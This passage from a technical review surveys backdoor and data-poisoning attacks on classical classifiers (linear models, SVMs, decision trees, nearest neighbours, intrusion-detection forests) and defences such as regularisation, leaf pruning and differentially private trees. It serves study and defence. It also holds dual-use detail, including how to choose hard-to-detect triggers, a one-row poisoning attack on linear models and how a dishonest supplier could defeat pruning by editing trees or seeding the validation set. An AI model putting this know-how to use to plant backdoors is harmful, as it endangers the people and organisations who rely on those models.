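| Poisoning rate | Linear model, strength 1 / 3 / 5 | Neuron, strength 1 / 3 / 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 15 / 28 / 59% | 97 / 99 / 100% |
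| 1% | 16 / 44 / 86% | 99 / 100 / 100% |
| 2.5% | 22 / 82 / 99% | 99 / 100 / 100% |

The attack in the first row failed, since the attacker would get the same 15% success rate without any poisoning. Seddik and Seddik show that if the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes, the trigger-only baseline of a linear model equals its ordinary error rate, and this model's clean accuracy was 85%. The same goes for ships and birds from CIFAR-10, where the success rate was 33% and the clean accuracy was 66%.

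These numbers come from simulated data. Seddik and Seddik drew 10,000 training points from Gaussian distributions with the same averages and spread as the real images. They also compared two versions of a neural network, one that adapted its features during training and one with frozen features. A weaker trigger was enough for the adaptive version at every poisoning rate.

The linear models did much worse for the attacker here than in the white-square experiment, and the likely reason is the trigger. Seddik and Seddik hid theirs in the direction in which images of the same class vary most. In their formula, the strength needed against a linear model is proportional to 1/(T√π), with

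T = √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v),

where Σ describes the spread within a class. T is small in directions with a lot of spread and large in directions with little. (Seddik and Seddik's own commentary has this the wrong way round, but it follows from their definition.) Clean digits hardly vary in the corner, so a white square there is about the easiest trigger a linear model could be given. The success rates of 97% to 100% do not carry over to triggers that blend in with normal variation.

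### How far to trust the digit results

Khan and Abusaqer did not test the square on unpoisoned models, so they give no trigger-only baseline. The baseline must be low for the random forest on MNIST. Clean digits are almost never bright in the corner, so an unpoisoned forest should rarely test those pixels, and adding the square should change almost nothing. That forest misclassified 105 of the 2,000 clean test images. Even if it had classified all of them as zeros, the baseline would be about 6%, compared with the attack's success rate of 100%.

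This is less clear for the linear models, again because of standardisation. If a corner pixel is faintly grey in just one or two clean training images, its standard deviation is tiny, and standardisation turns a white pixel into an input of a hundred units or more. Even a small weight could then push all triggered images into the same class. This probably doesn't explain the results, since that class would have to happen to be 0 for both models and both datasets, but a baseline test would have settled the question.

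All the runs used the same random seed. With about 1,800 triggered test images, chance alone can move a success rate near 98.5% by about half a point in either direction, and poisoning different images could move it further. The experiment therefore supports the conclusion that all three models are easy to backdoor with this trigger, but it does not support ranking them. It also does not show whether they are easier or harder to backdoor than a neural network. The BadNets network's success rate on digits, at least 99.91%, was higher than the two linear models' rates but not the forest's, and Gu and colleagues used a different training set and different poisoning rates.

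### Nearest neighbours and naive Bayes

A nearest-neighbour classifier has no training phase in the usual sense. It stores the training examples and gives a new input the most common label among the k most similar ones. With the usual straight-line distance, a white square adds at most 9 to the squared distance between a triggered image and each clean one, and nothing to the distance between two triggered images. This makes poisoned images more likely to be among the k nearest, but the distance also depends on the rest of the image.

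Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, derive how much poison such a model can take. Each poisoned example can corrupt only one vote. If the leading class has s_a votes and the runner-up s_b, then, ties aside, the answer cannot change as long as the number of poisoned examples is at most

⌈(s_a − s_b)/2⌉ − 1.

If three neighbours all agree, their vote can withstand one poisoned example. With 5,000 neighbours, the number Jia and colleagues used on MNIST, a vote of 3,000 to 1,000 can withstand 999. Using more neighbours lowers accuracy on clean data. Jia and colleagues tested these guarantees with a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in the bottom right corner and found them about as strong as against ordinary poisoning. They attribute this to the square not changing a clean classifier's prediction. That also suggests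 a low trigger-only baseline.

The guarantee is a worst-case limit and doesn't measure how often a real attack works. *RAB* (2020), a paper on a defence that adds noise to the training data, tests backdoored nearest-neighbour models that use three neighbours. Without the defence, the models classified none of the triggered inputs correctly, because the test set contained only inputs on which the attack had already succeeded. The paper therefore confirms that nearest-neighbour models can have backdoors, but it doesn't give the attack's success rate. With the defence, the models classified 50% to 58% of those inputs correctly on Spambase, a table of email features, but about 8% on MNIST.

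There is even less evidence for naive Bayes, which estimates how likely each feature value is within each class and multiplies these probabilities as if the features were independent. *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* includes a version of it, but the model performed very poorly even before any labels were flipped, and the experiment had no backdoor.

A calculation suggests that naive Bayes would be very vulnerable to the white square. At the 5% rate, about a third of the images labelled 0 have a white corner. If the model treats pixels as on or off, a white corner pixel has a probability of about 1/3 in class 0 and close to zero in every other class. Multiplying nine such factors would outweigh almost anything in the rest of the image. For an ordinary zero, the black corner would multiply the class 0 likelihood by (2/3)⁹ ≈ 0.03, a reduction that the other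 775 pixels can usually make up for.

### Brain signals: the same classifiers with mixed results

*EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks* (2020) also tests backdoors on simple classifiers, which here sort recordings of electrical brain activity. The trigger is a train of small pulses added to the signal. The attack on logistic regression succeeded more than 99% of the time on P300, a dataset of brain responses to rare stimuli. It succeeded far less often in some settings on motor imagery, where people imagine moving parts of their body.

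*Active Poisoning* (2024) describes a similar experiment with SVMs at a 5% poisoning rate, but adds a trigger-only baseline. When the attacker chose the examples to poison at random, the success rate on P300 was 91.8%, against a baseline of 13.5%. On a dataset of brain responses to errors, the success rate was 32.4%, against 9.1%, and choosing the examples more cleverly raised it only to 41.4%. On motor imagery, it was zero with or without poisoning.

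The classifier was an SVM each time, but the data and preprocessing differed. One kind of filter combined the recording channels for P300 and the error responses, and another kind did so for motor imagery. A filter that removes most of the trigger, or spreads it over features that already vary a lot, would leave a linear model with little to learn from. The experiment doesn't isolate the filter's effect, so this explanation is a guess, but it fits the theory that a linear model learns a trigger most easily where clean data hardly vary.

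## Regularised linear and kernel classifiers that resist the trigger

Some linear models trained on brain signals failed to learn a trigger, for reasons that remain unclear. Strong regularisation is a way to cause the same failure deliberately. In *Backdoor learning curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024) found linear and kernel classifiers that label clean images almost perfectly and largely resist a backdoor attack on their training data. They first presented the work at a workshop in 2021. Cinà's doctoral thesis, *Vulnerability of Machine Learning*, gives many numbers that the article only plots.

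### The backdoor learning curve

Cinà and colleagues let the poisoned examples into the training gradually. Let D be the clean training data, P the poisoned examples, and L the loss of a model with weights w on a set of examples. Training then looks for

w*(β) = the w that minimises L(D, w) + β · L(P, w) + λ · Ω(w).

The regularisation penalty Ω(w) is usually the squared length of the weight vector, and λ sets its strength. (SVM software often uses C = 1/λ instead, so a small C means strong regularisation.) The number β sets how much the poisoned examples count. At β = 0 the model is unpoisoned, and at β = 1 it is trained on the poisoned dataset in the ordinary way.

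The backdoor learning curve shows the loss on triggered test images, measured against the attacker's labels, as β rises from 0 to 1. If the curve drops early, the model learns the backdoor easily. At β = 0, the curve shows the trigger-only baseline as a loss instead of a success rate.

The steepness of the curve at β = 0 gives the backdoor learning slope. At the minimum, the gradient of the objective is zero, and it has to stay zero as β changes. This condition determines how the weights move once the poisoned examples begin to count:

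dw*/dβ = −H⁻¹ ∇L(P, w*),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the objective. The loss on the triggered test images P′ therefore changes at the rate

dL(P′, w*)/dβ = −∇L(P′, w*) · H⁻¹ ∇L(P, w*).

When the poisoned training images and the triggered test images pull the weights in the same direction, this rate is negative and the loss falls. Regularisation acts through H. A squared-length penalty adds 2λ to each diagonal entry, which makes H⁻¹ smaller, so the same poison moves the weights less. Cinà and colleagues rescale the rate to lie between −1 and 1:

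slope = −(2/π) · arctan(dL/dβ at β = 0).

A slope near 0 means that a little poison has almost no effect, and a slope near 1 means that the loss drops steeply.

The unscaled rate is a sum of influence functions over every pair of a poisoned training image and a triggered test image. An influence function, a tool from robust statistics that Koh and Liang brought to modern machine learning in 2017, estimates how the loss on one test example would change if one training example counted slightly more. The calculation starts from the clean model, so a defender can compare many values of λ without retraining on poisoned data each time. However, it requires examples of the trigger, and a real defender would have to guess what the trigger looks like.

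### Pairs of classes, with one trigger for each

Cinà and colleagues trained the simple models to tell two classes apart, using three pairs of classes from each of three datasets. The pairs included the digits 7 and 1 from MNIST, airplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10, and trucks and tench (a fish) from Imagenette, a ten-class photograph dataset. Each task had 1,500 training and 500 test images. The models were a linear SVM, logistic regression, a ridge classifier (which fits a linear score to the labels +1 and −1 by least squares) and an SVM with the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−γ‖x − z‖²).

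The models were trained on raw pixel values between 0 and 1 for the MNIST digits, and on features from AlexNet, a pretrained neural network, for the photographs. Only the MNIST results therefore concern a simple model on its own.

The attack had to make the classifier mistake each of the two classes for the other. A linear model cannot learn this with a single trigger, because a fixed pattern shifts every score in the same direction. Cinà and colleagues therefore gave each class its own random patch in the bottom right corner, measuring 3 by 3 pixels on MNIST and 8 by 8 on CIFAR-10. On Imagenette, the trigger was a faint pattern across the whole image. They plotted learning curves for poisoning rates of 1%, 10% and 20%, and measured the success rates below at 10%.

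### Settings where the backdoor fails

The clearest results are for the RBF SVM on airplanes and frogs. This excerpt from the grid in Cinà's thesis gives the accuracy on clean images and then the attack success rate for models trained on the poisoned data.

| λ | γ = 0.0001 | γ = 0.0003 | γ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96% / 90% | 96% / 90% | 97% / 88% |
| 1 | 98% / 23% | 98% / 66% | 98% / 81% |
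| 2.15 | 97% / 7% | 98% / 34% | 98% / 60% |
| 10 | 96% / 5% | 97% / 5% | 97% / 9% |

With γ = 0.0001, raising λ from 0.01 to 10 cut the attack's success rate from 90% to 5% and left clean accuracy at 96%. Such a model misclassifies about 4% of clean images anyway, so a 5% success rate suggests that the attack had almost no effect. Regularisation accounted for most of the protection, since a smaller γ gave none at λ = 0.01.

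The grid also suggests ordinary tuning could easily miss the safe settings. In the row for λ = 1, all three models reach 98% accuracy on clean images, but the attack succeeds 23%, 66% or 81% of the time. Someone choosing by clean accuracy alone would have no reason to prefer the model with the 23% rate. Cinà and colleagues recommend the strongest regularisation that still gives acceptable accuracy, a rule that doesn't require knowing the trigger.

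Linear models behaved the same way. On the digits 7 and 1, the attack on the linear SVM succeeded 93% of the time at λ = 0.1 and 5% at λ = 100. For the ridge classifier, the rate was 100% at λ = 1 and 4% at λ = 1,000. The values of λ are not comparable across models because each model has a different loss. The thesis does not give the matching clean accuracies, but Cinà and colleagues stated in the 2021 workshop version that clean accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 was above 90% in all the settings they tried there except one, which used an RBF SVM.

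One sentence in the journal article appears to be mistaken in placing the safe region for linear classifiers at low regularisation. The numbers above and the article's conclusion indicate that the region is at strong regularisation, and a poster by Cinà and colleagues also describes the safe classifiers as the less complex ones.

### Why a small trigger is expensive

A short calculation shows why a penalty on weights works against a small patch. Suppose the trigger changes k pixels from 0 to 1, and the backdoor has to shift a linear score by S. The k weights must then add up to S. The cheapest way to do this is to give each of them the value S/k, which adds

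k × (S/k)² = S²/k

to the squared length of the weight vector.

An SVM uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·s), where s is the score and y is the label. The loss is zero when y·s is at least 1. Suppose an image has a score of −3.5, and its poisoned copy is labelled +1. The copy needs a score of at least +1 to have no loss, so the trigger must add S = 4.5. The regularisation penalty for this is 4.5²/9 = 2.25 with a 3-by-3 patch, but only 4.5²/64 ≈ 0.32 with an 8-by-8 patch.

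Training pays this cost only if it saves enough loss. With m poisoned examples of this kind, each unit of shift lowers the total loss by m until the loss reaches zero. If the penalty is (λ/2)‖w‖², a shift of S changes the objective by

−mS + λS²/(2k),

which is lowest at S = mk/λ. For 75 poisoned examples, 9 pixels and λ = 200, this gives about 3.4. The score rises from −3.5 to −0.1, and the model still assigns the image to its true class. With a 6-by-6 patch, the formula gives 13.5, so training makes the full shift of 4.5 and the backdoor works.

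This simplified calculation keeps all other weights fixed. In practice, stronger regularisation also moves the score of −3.5 that the trigger has to overcome closer to zero, which helps the attacker a little. The penalty affects the clean task less than the backdoor because many more examples support the same weights. The difference between a 7 and a 1 is also spread over many pixels, so each weight can stay small.

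The trained models fit this account. In most of the linear classifiers, the weight vector grew longer as β increased, and a poisoned SVM for digits had large weights in the corner where the trigger sat. Cinà and colleagues also identified the seven training images that most influenced a prediction. Many of these images contained the trigger when the model was weakly regularised, but not when it was strongly regularised.

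In an RBF SVM, a small γ acts like extra regularisation. The kernel is then nearly linear in the inputs, with the inputs multiplied by √(2γ), so the same shift in the score needs larger weights. This can help only if the penalty on weights is large enough to matter, which would explain why γ made no difference at λ = 0.01.

Pixel scale matters for the same reason. If the trigger moves each pixel by v instead of 1, the penalty falls to S²/(kv²). With the standardised pixels of Khan and Abusaqer (v ≈ 4.6 at a 5% poisoning rate), the penalty for a nine-pixel trigger is about 0.11 instead of 2.25.

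### Larger triggers and more poison

The safe settings protect much less against a larger patch. The table gives attack success rates from Cinà's thesis, first with strong and then with weak regularisation. Each combination of model and dataset uses the same two values of λ for both patch sizes.

| Model | Digits, 3×3 | Digits, 6×6 | Airplanes and frogs, 8×8 | Airplanes and frogs, 16×16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
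| Logistic regression | 17 / 94% | 94 / 99% | 7 / 69% | 15 / 94% |
| Linear SVM | 5 / 93% | 78 / 98% | 7 / 85% | 27 / 97% |
| Ridge classifier | 4 / 100% | 40 / 100% | 14 / 80% | 81 / 95% |
| RBF SVM | 4 / 90% | 9 / 99% | 10 / 83% | 16 / 99% |

For logistic regression on digits, doubling the side of the patch removed nearly all of the protection. The RBF SVM was the most resistant, with attack success rates of 9% and 16% for the larger patches. A defender could increase λ further, but Cinà and colleagues found that larger triggers leave fewer settings that are both accurate and robust. Larger patches are also easier to see, since a 16-by-16 patch covers a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image.

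On Imagenette, the faintest trigger succeeded at most 17% of the time with weak regularisation, so its failure against strongly regularised models is little evidence that regularisation helps. A more visible version succeeded 90% to 93% of the time with weak regularisation and 17% to 35% with strong regularisation. Some settings resisted it better, including an RBF SVM that kept 99% clean accuracy while the visible trigger succeeded only 9% of the time.

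The exact percentages vary somewhat. For the visible pattern, the thesis gives both 9% and 27% for an RBF SVM with the same λ and γ. For logistic regression on the digits 7 and 1, the success rate under strong regularisation is 28% in the workshop version and 17% in the thesis. These differences are small compared with the gap between strong and weak regularisation, but they make it hard to say where the safe region ends.

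There is less evidence on the effect of the poisoning rate. Cinà and colleagues do not report success rates for the simple models at 1% or 20%, so the grid above applies only to 10%. The learning curves did become steeper as the rate rose from 1% to 20%, and 1%, or 15 images, was enough to make the loss drop quickly for flexible models. Strongly regularised models generally learned more slowly. In the simplified calculation, the shift depends on m times k, so doubling the number of poisoned images helps the attacker as much as doubling the number of pixels.

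For comparison, they fine-tuned two image networks, ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50, on all ten Imagenette classes. Clean accuracy was between 96% and 99% throughout.

| Network | Passes over the data | Success at 5% poison | Success at 15% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 42% | 88% |
| ResNet-18 | 50 | 53% | 89% |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 72% | 94% |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 81% | 95% |

The larger network and longer training both helped the attacker, especially at the lower poisoning rate. But this is a ten-class task with different poisoning rates, and the experiment did not vary a weight penalty for the networks, so it can't show whether regularisation could protect a network as it did the SVMs.

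The backdoor learning slope was not very informative for the neural networks. The exact formula is unstable for them, so Cinà and colleagues estimated the slope by raising β from 0 to 0.01. All eight estimates were above 0.995. For ResNet-18 with 10 passes, the estimate was the same at both poisoning rates, although the attack's success rate more than doubled.

### Memorisation capacity

Manoj and Blum approach the question from the other side and ask when a class of models has any room for a backdoor. Their answer uses a quantity called memorisation capacity. Let h* be the rule that labels all clean data correctly, and let 𝓗 be the set of classifiers that the training can choose from. The memorisation capacity is the largest number k for which there are k separate sets of inputs X₁, …, X_k with this property: for every way of assigning a label to each set, some classifier in 𝓗

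- gives every input in each set the label assigned to that set, and
- agrees with h* on clean data with probability 1.

Memorisation capacity measures how much a model can memorise on top of its real task. The usual measure of complexity, the VC dimension, is the largest number of points that the classifiers in 𝓗 can label in every possible way. Memorisation capacity is never larger than the VC dimension and, unlike it, also depends on the clean data.

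To apply this to backdoors, Manoj and Blum count only sets that the attacker can reach by adding a permitted trigger to inputs from outside the target class. The trigger must not change the true label. Their main theorem has two directions. If the capacity is at least 1, a backdoor attack exists, and it needs a number of poisoned examples on the order of

(VC(𝓗) + log(1/δ)) / ε,

where ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail and δ is the chance that the whole attack fails. If the capacity is 0, no attack can meet their conditions. A capacity of k allows k different backdoors at once.

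For linear classifiers, the capacity depends on whether the clean data fill the input space. If the inputs have d dimensions but the clean data lie in a subspace of only s dimensions, the capacity is at least d − s. Nine pixels that are black in every clean image therefore allow at least nine triggers. The capacity is 0 if clean data occur everywhere in a convex region around the origin and the classifier's boundary passes through the origin. Any tilt of the boundary then changes the labels in a wedge of the region, which always contains some clean data.

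More flexible models can have spare capacity even when clean data occur everywhere. In Manoj and Blum's example, inputs lie between 0 and 1, and a classifier may switch its answer up to d times along that line. If the true rule needs only s switches, the spare capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down. A decision tree that splits on one feature is such a classifier, and two spare splits can isolate a narrow range around one value, such as a requested loan of 20,137.

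Manoj and Blum's impossibility result rules out only attacks in which some classifier in 𝓗 fits both the clean and the poisoned training data without error. An attacker who accepts a small loss of clean accuracy could still succeed where the capacity is 0. Conversely, positive capacity guarantees a backdoor only if the learner minimises only training errors. The RBF SVM on airplanes and frogs learned the backdoor at one value of λ but not at another, so it was flexible enough to learn it, and whether it did depended on the penalty.

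Manoj and Blum also consider a learner with limited weights. Suppose every clean input has a score of at least 1 on the correct side, the weight vector has length at most 1/γ, and the trigger has length at most γ. (Here γ is the margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest clean data, and has nothing to do with the kernel.) The trigger can then shift a score by at most

‖w‖ · ‖η‖ ≤ (1/γ) · γ = 1.

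The trigger would have to shift a score by 2 to turn −1 into the +1 that the false label requires. With enough poisoned examples in the training set, no permitted weight vector can therefore bring the training loss to zero. This is the same as the weight-norm argument, but with a limit on the vector's length instead of a penalty. It does not prove that the backdoor fails, since a learner facing many poisoned examples may fit them at the expense of some clean ones. However, a learner who expected zero loss would notice that something was wrong.

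### Poison share, trigger direction and a single poisoned row

Later theory drops the assumption that the learner makes no errors. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) treats any learning method as an estimator of class probabilities, so its bounds can cover kernels and trees as well as networks. In this analysis, the poisoning rate, the direction and length of the trigger, and the distribution of the clean data determine the result of an attack. For a given length, the best trigger points in the direction where the clean data thin out fastest. If the clean data lie in a subspace, the trigger can be arbitrarily short. Images that all have a black corner are such a case, and Seddik and Seddik's formula for linear models implies the same result.

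The poisoning rate ρ is the share of the training data that is poisoned. If a model's average error on all the training data is r, its error is at most r/(1 − ρ) on the clean part and r/ρ on the poisoned part. At ρ = 10%, that is about 1.1r and 10r. (The full bounds have further terms.) A small r therefore guarantees the attacker's success, but a strongly regularised model may fit the poisoned part badly, and r is then too large to guarantee this.

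The bound on the poisoned part becomes useless when only one of n training examples is poisoned, because it grows to n times r. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that a single example can nevertheless be enough if the attacker may make it very large. Take a direction that clean data never use, and a poisoned row of length r in that direction with the label +1. If the SVM puts weight a on the direction, the row adds

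½a² + C · max(0, 1 − ra)

to the training objective. Training increases a until it reaches Cr or the row's score ra reaches 1, whichever comes first. The score reaches 1 if r is at least 1/√C. To use the backdoor, the attacker adds the poisoned row to an input B times over, where B is the largest score, positive or negative, that the model gives to clean inputs. This raises the score by at least B, enough to cancel any clean score. Predictions on clean data do not change at all.

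If the attacker doesn't know an unused direction, a random one works with high probability, but the row has to be longer:

r > ½ (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)).

Here R is the greatest length of a clean row, and τ limits how closely any clean row aligns with the random direction. In the worst case, with 1,000 training rows, R = 1, τ = 0.1 and C = 1, the poisoned row must be about 100 times as long as the longest clean one. On real datasets, including tabular ones such as Spambase, Peinemann and colleagues reached a 100% success rate with much shorter rows and saw no loss of clean performance. They did not study whether an outlier check would catch the poisoned row.

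Regularisation alone cannot stop this attack. Raising λ from 1 to 100 lowers C from 1 to 0.01, but the attacker can offset this by making the row ten times longer. The attacker could not do this in the digit experiments, because pixel values stop at 1 and a 3-by-3 patch on a black corner therefore has a length of at most 3. Many columns in a table, such as income or transaction amount, have no natural upper limit. A linear model on such data would need both strong regularisation and a cap on each column, applied to the training rows and to the inputs the model later receives.

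## Network intrusion detectors: removing a backdoor from a random forest

Strong regularisation can keep a linear model from learning a backdoor, but it doesn't help someone who buys a finished model. Bachl, Hartl and colleagues (2019) consider such a buyer in *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems*. In their scenario, a security company trains a model to detect attacks in network traffic and sells it, possibly with a backdoor that lets certain attacks through. In an early direct comparison of random forests and neural networks, the researchers planted the same backdoor in a forest of 100 trees and a perceptron with five fully connected layers of 512 neurons each, then tried to remove it from both.

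### A trigger in the packet header

The models classify flows. A flow is the series of packets that two computers exchange over one connection, and its features include the protocol, the duration and the sizes of the packets. Bachl and colleagues added statistics on the time to live (TTL), a number in each packet's header. Each router lowers this number by one and discards the packet if it reaches zero, so that packets cannot circulate forever. The TTL is almost always constant within a normal flow. It varied in only 7 of more than 2 million flows in one dataset, UNSW-NB15, and in 965 of more than 2.3 million flows in the other, CIC-IDS-2017.

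The trigger raises the TTL of a flow's first packet by one if it is below 128 and lowers it by one if it is above. In a flow of ten packets that all have a TTL of 64, changing the first to 65 raises the mean to 64.1 and the standard deviation from 0 to about 0.3. The models learned from the poisoned training data to classify such flows as harmless.

| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | Attacks detected without the trigger | Attack success rate |
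|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | random forest | 99.0% | 85.0% | 100% |
| UNSW-NB15 | perceptron | 98.9% | 82.9% | 99.8% |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | random forest | 99.7% | 99.3% | 100% |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | perceptron | 99.8% | 99.2% | 100% |

The random forest was as easy to backdoor as the neural network. Bachl and colleagues do not report the poisoning rate or how often the trigger fools a model without the backdoor. On UNSW-NB15 that baseline is probably well above zero, because the forest misses 15% of the attacks even without the trigger. On CIC-IDS-2017 the forest misses less than 1%, so the backdoor probably accounts for nearly all of the trigger's success there.

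### Leaf pruning

Fine-Pruning deletes neurons that clean data rarely activate, and Bachl and colleagues apply the same idea to the leaves of a random forest. The defender needs the trained forest and a validation set of clean flows.

1. Send the clean flows through every tree and count how many reach each leaf.
2. Leave the leaves that answer "attack" alone, since the attacker wants attacks to pass as harmless.
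3. Remove the "harmless" leaves one by one, starting with the least used.
4. If two leaves are equally used, remove the one nearer the root first. A planted rule probably needs fewer tests than the rules for real traffic, so its leaves should be shallower.

Suppose a node sends flows to a "harmless" leaf if the standard deviation of their TTL is above 0.1, and to an "attack" leaf otherwise. If no clean flow reaches the "harmless" leaf, it is among the first leaves removed. Only the "attack" leaf then remains, so the tree classifies every flow that reaches the node as an attack, with or without the trigger.

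On UNSW-NB15, this cut the attack's success rate to almost zero. Accuracy stayed above 99% even with 90% of the leaves removed, and the method still worked with only 1% of the original validation set. But accuracy is a lenient measure here, because the figures in the table imply that only about 3% of the flows are attacks. A forest could miss around 30% of them and still score 99%.

On CIC-IDS-2017, the backdoor still worked about 30% of the time after pruning. Bachl and colleagues attribute this to normal flows whose TTL varies. A sample of 300,000 flows from CIC-IDS-2017 would contain about 126 of them, but a sample of the same size from UNSW-NB15 would contain only about one. Some of these flows reach the same leaves as the triggered attacks, which makes the leaves look useful. Sparing the "attack" leaves helped a lot on UNSW-NB15 but not on CIC-IDS-2017. The depth rule removed the backdoor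 considerably earlier in the pruning.

A linear model learns a trigger most easily when the trigger lies where clean data hardly vary. Leaf pruning works best against such triggers, so an attacker who picks a rarer pattern to make the backdoor reliable also makes it easier to remove by pruning.

### Why the perceptron kept its backdoor

Bachl and colleagues pruned the perceptron's least active neurons, first across all layers, then only in the last layer and only in the first. The backdoor survived every time, and clean accuracy fell once they had removed too many neurons. They then tried three other things, none of which helped. They counted how often a neuron was active instead of how strongly. They checked whether dropout, which randomly switches neurons off during training, was to blame. They also reversed the backdoor so that it made harmless flows look like attacks, in case the small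 number of attacks in the data was the problem.

They then measured how strongly each neuron's activity correlated with the presence of the trigger. If the network kept separate neurons for the backdoor, the correlations would be close to either 1 or 0. Many were in between, so most neurons seem to handle both the backdoor and normal traffic. In a tree, a leaf that no clean flow reaches plays no part in classifying normal traffic. This difference probably explains why pruning worked on the forest and not on the perceptron.

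Fine-tuning on clean flows weakened the backdoor only slightly and took more computation than training a new model. Pruning followed by fine-tuning weakened it noticeably only when Bachl and colleagues pruned part of the first layer, and then mainly on CIC-IDS-2017. They suspect this worked because the trigger was so simple, and they do not consider the method reliable. Their experiment covers one trigger and one network design. Liu and colleagues had removed backdoors from image networks in the same way.

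### Partial dependence plots

A buyer who can get a model elsewhere only needs to detect the backdoor. Bachl and colleagues used partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average output changes with one feature. To draw one, they set the feature to the same value w in every flow of a dataset, average the model's outputs, and repeat this for other values of w:

PD(w) = (1/n) Σ f(x with feature i set to w),

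where the sum runs over the n flows and an output of 1 means "attack". For the perceptron trained on CIC-IDS-2017, the curve for the standard deviation of the TTL dropped sharply at certain low values. An expert would expect this feature to make almost no difference, so the drop is suspicious. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it works on forests as well.

Changing one feature alone can create impossible flows, such as one whose minimum and maximum TTL are equal but whose TTL standard deviation is 0.3. Accumulated local effects plots mostly avoid this problem. For each value w, they use only flows whose real value is close to w (the ten closest in this experiment), measure how the output responds to a small change in the feature, and add up the responses.

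Both kinds of plot can give false alarms. The average TTL also strongly influenced the models, because attacks and normal traffic in these datasets happen to have different TTLs. An attacker could exploit this weakness, but it is not a planted backdoor. Bachl and colleagues recommend leaving out features that a model does not need. The planted backdoor would have been impossible without the TTL statistics.

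The plots can also miss a backdoor. If the trigger consists of two unusual values, changing one of them does nothing and both curves stay flat. A trigger such as a loan request for 20,137 shows up only if the plot includes that amount. (A logic solver can search for combinations of values in a finished tree ensemble, as a later section explains.)

### An attacker who expects pruning

Leaf pruning depends on the trigger being rare in clean traffic, so an attacker might evade it by choosing a pattern that normal flows sometimes contain. In CIC-IDS-2017, the TTL varied in only about one flow in 2,400, and that was enough for part of the backdoor to survive pruning. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2023) uses a Bayesian network, a statistical model, to generate less conspicuous triggers. The aim was to hide the poisoning campaign, but triggers that resemble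 normal traffic might also survive pruning.

A dishonest supplier can also edit the trees, adding redundant tests above a backdoor leaf to push it deeper so that the depth rule no longer removes it early. A defender who removes every unused leaf would still remove it. Tampering with the validation set would be more effective. Bachl and colleagues recommend that suppliers include a validation set with the forest, but a dishonest supplier could add triggered flows to it so that the backdoor leaves appear to be used. Buyers should therefore collect their own clean flows, and the UNSW-NB15 result suggests that they may not need many.

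Bachl and colleagues did not test an attacker who plans for pruning, and no one seems to have done so since. Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori (2024), in *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees*, note that researchers have done little work on attacks that make tree ensembles misclassify chosen inputs while leaving their general performance intact.

### Training a tree with random noise

A defender who trains the model can intervene earlier. In *Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning*, Vos, Vos and colleagues (2023) tested differential privacy as a defence against a trigger. Differential privacy protects the people whose data a model learns from by adding randomness to the training, so that adding or removing one row changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise.

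This also limits what a poisoned row can do. If an attacker adds x rows, then on average

attack success rate ≤ 1 − e^(−xε) · (1 − success rate without poison).

Suppose the trigger alone succeeds 10% of the time. With ε = 0.01, the limit is about 19% for 10 poisoned rows and 71% for 112. With ε = 0.1, it is 67% for 10 rows and practically 100% for 112, where it no longer guarantees anything.

PrivaTree, the algorithm by Vos and colleagues, divides each numerical feature into ten bins and considers only the boundaries between bins as thresholds. It chooses each split at random, strongly favouring splits that lower the impurity, and labels the leaves by a noisy vote. Vos and colleagues tested it on the digits 0 and 1 from MNIST, with trees at most four splits deep. The attacker copied some zeros, added a pattern to the bottom right corner of each copy and labelled the copies as ones.

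Poisoning about one of the 11,200 training images (0.01%) made the attack on an ordinary tree succeed almost every time. Zeros and ones are easy to tell apart, so the tree probably soon reaches a node that contains little besides zeros and the poisoned image. A corner pixel may then offer the best remaining split. The poisoned image was an ordinary digit with a mark in the corner, whereas the one-row attack on linear models can need an unusually large row.

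The attack on PrivaTree succeeded less than 20% of the time on average, even with 1% of the data poisoned. A split that separates a few images from thousands barely lowers the impurity, so the algorithm is unlikely to choose it. However, accuracy on clean images fell from 99.6% for the ordinary tree to 95.1% with ε = 0.1 and 77.7% with ε = 0.01. Because the noisiest trees misclassify about 22% of clean images, a success rate below 20% may not reflect any backdoor effect.

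The loss of accuracy can be larger on tabular data. On a two-class credit dataset, an ordinary tree was 74.8% accurate, while PrivaTree with ε = 0.1 was 52.3% accurate, barely better than guessing.

Tests of other training-time defences on backdoored trees seem to be rare. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024) includes some tests on boosted trees and neural networks, using botnet traffic and Windows programs.

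### Splitting the training data

A different defence trains many models on separate parts of the data and lets them vote. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives a guarantee for this method. Each training row goes to exactly one model, so a poisoned row can corrupt at most one vote. As with nearest neighbours, the number of poisoned rows needed to change the answer depends on the margin of the vote. If 1,000 trees vote 700 to 300, an attacker would need at least 200.

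The guarantee also applies to an input with a trigger. If the trees' vote on that input has a large enough margin, an ensemble trained without the poison would have given the same answer. This does not help if the trigger also makes unpoisoned models misclassify the input. Vos and colleagues trained 1,000 trees in this way and obtained strong guarantees on tabular data, but did not report testing the ensemble on inputs with a trigger.

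*On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning* applies the idea to whole forests, in ensembles of 3 to 21. When 35% of the labels in a dataset of Android apps were flipped at random, a single forest's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 76.3%, while the accuracy of an ensemble of 21 forests fell only from 97.1% to 96.2%. Random changes to feature values hardly affected even a single forest. The experiments did not test backdoor triggers.

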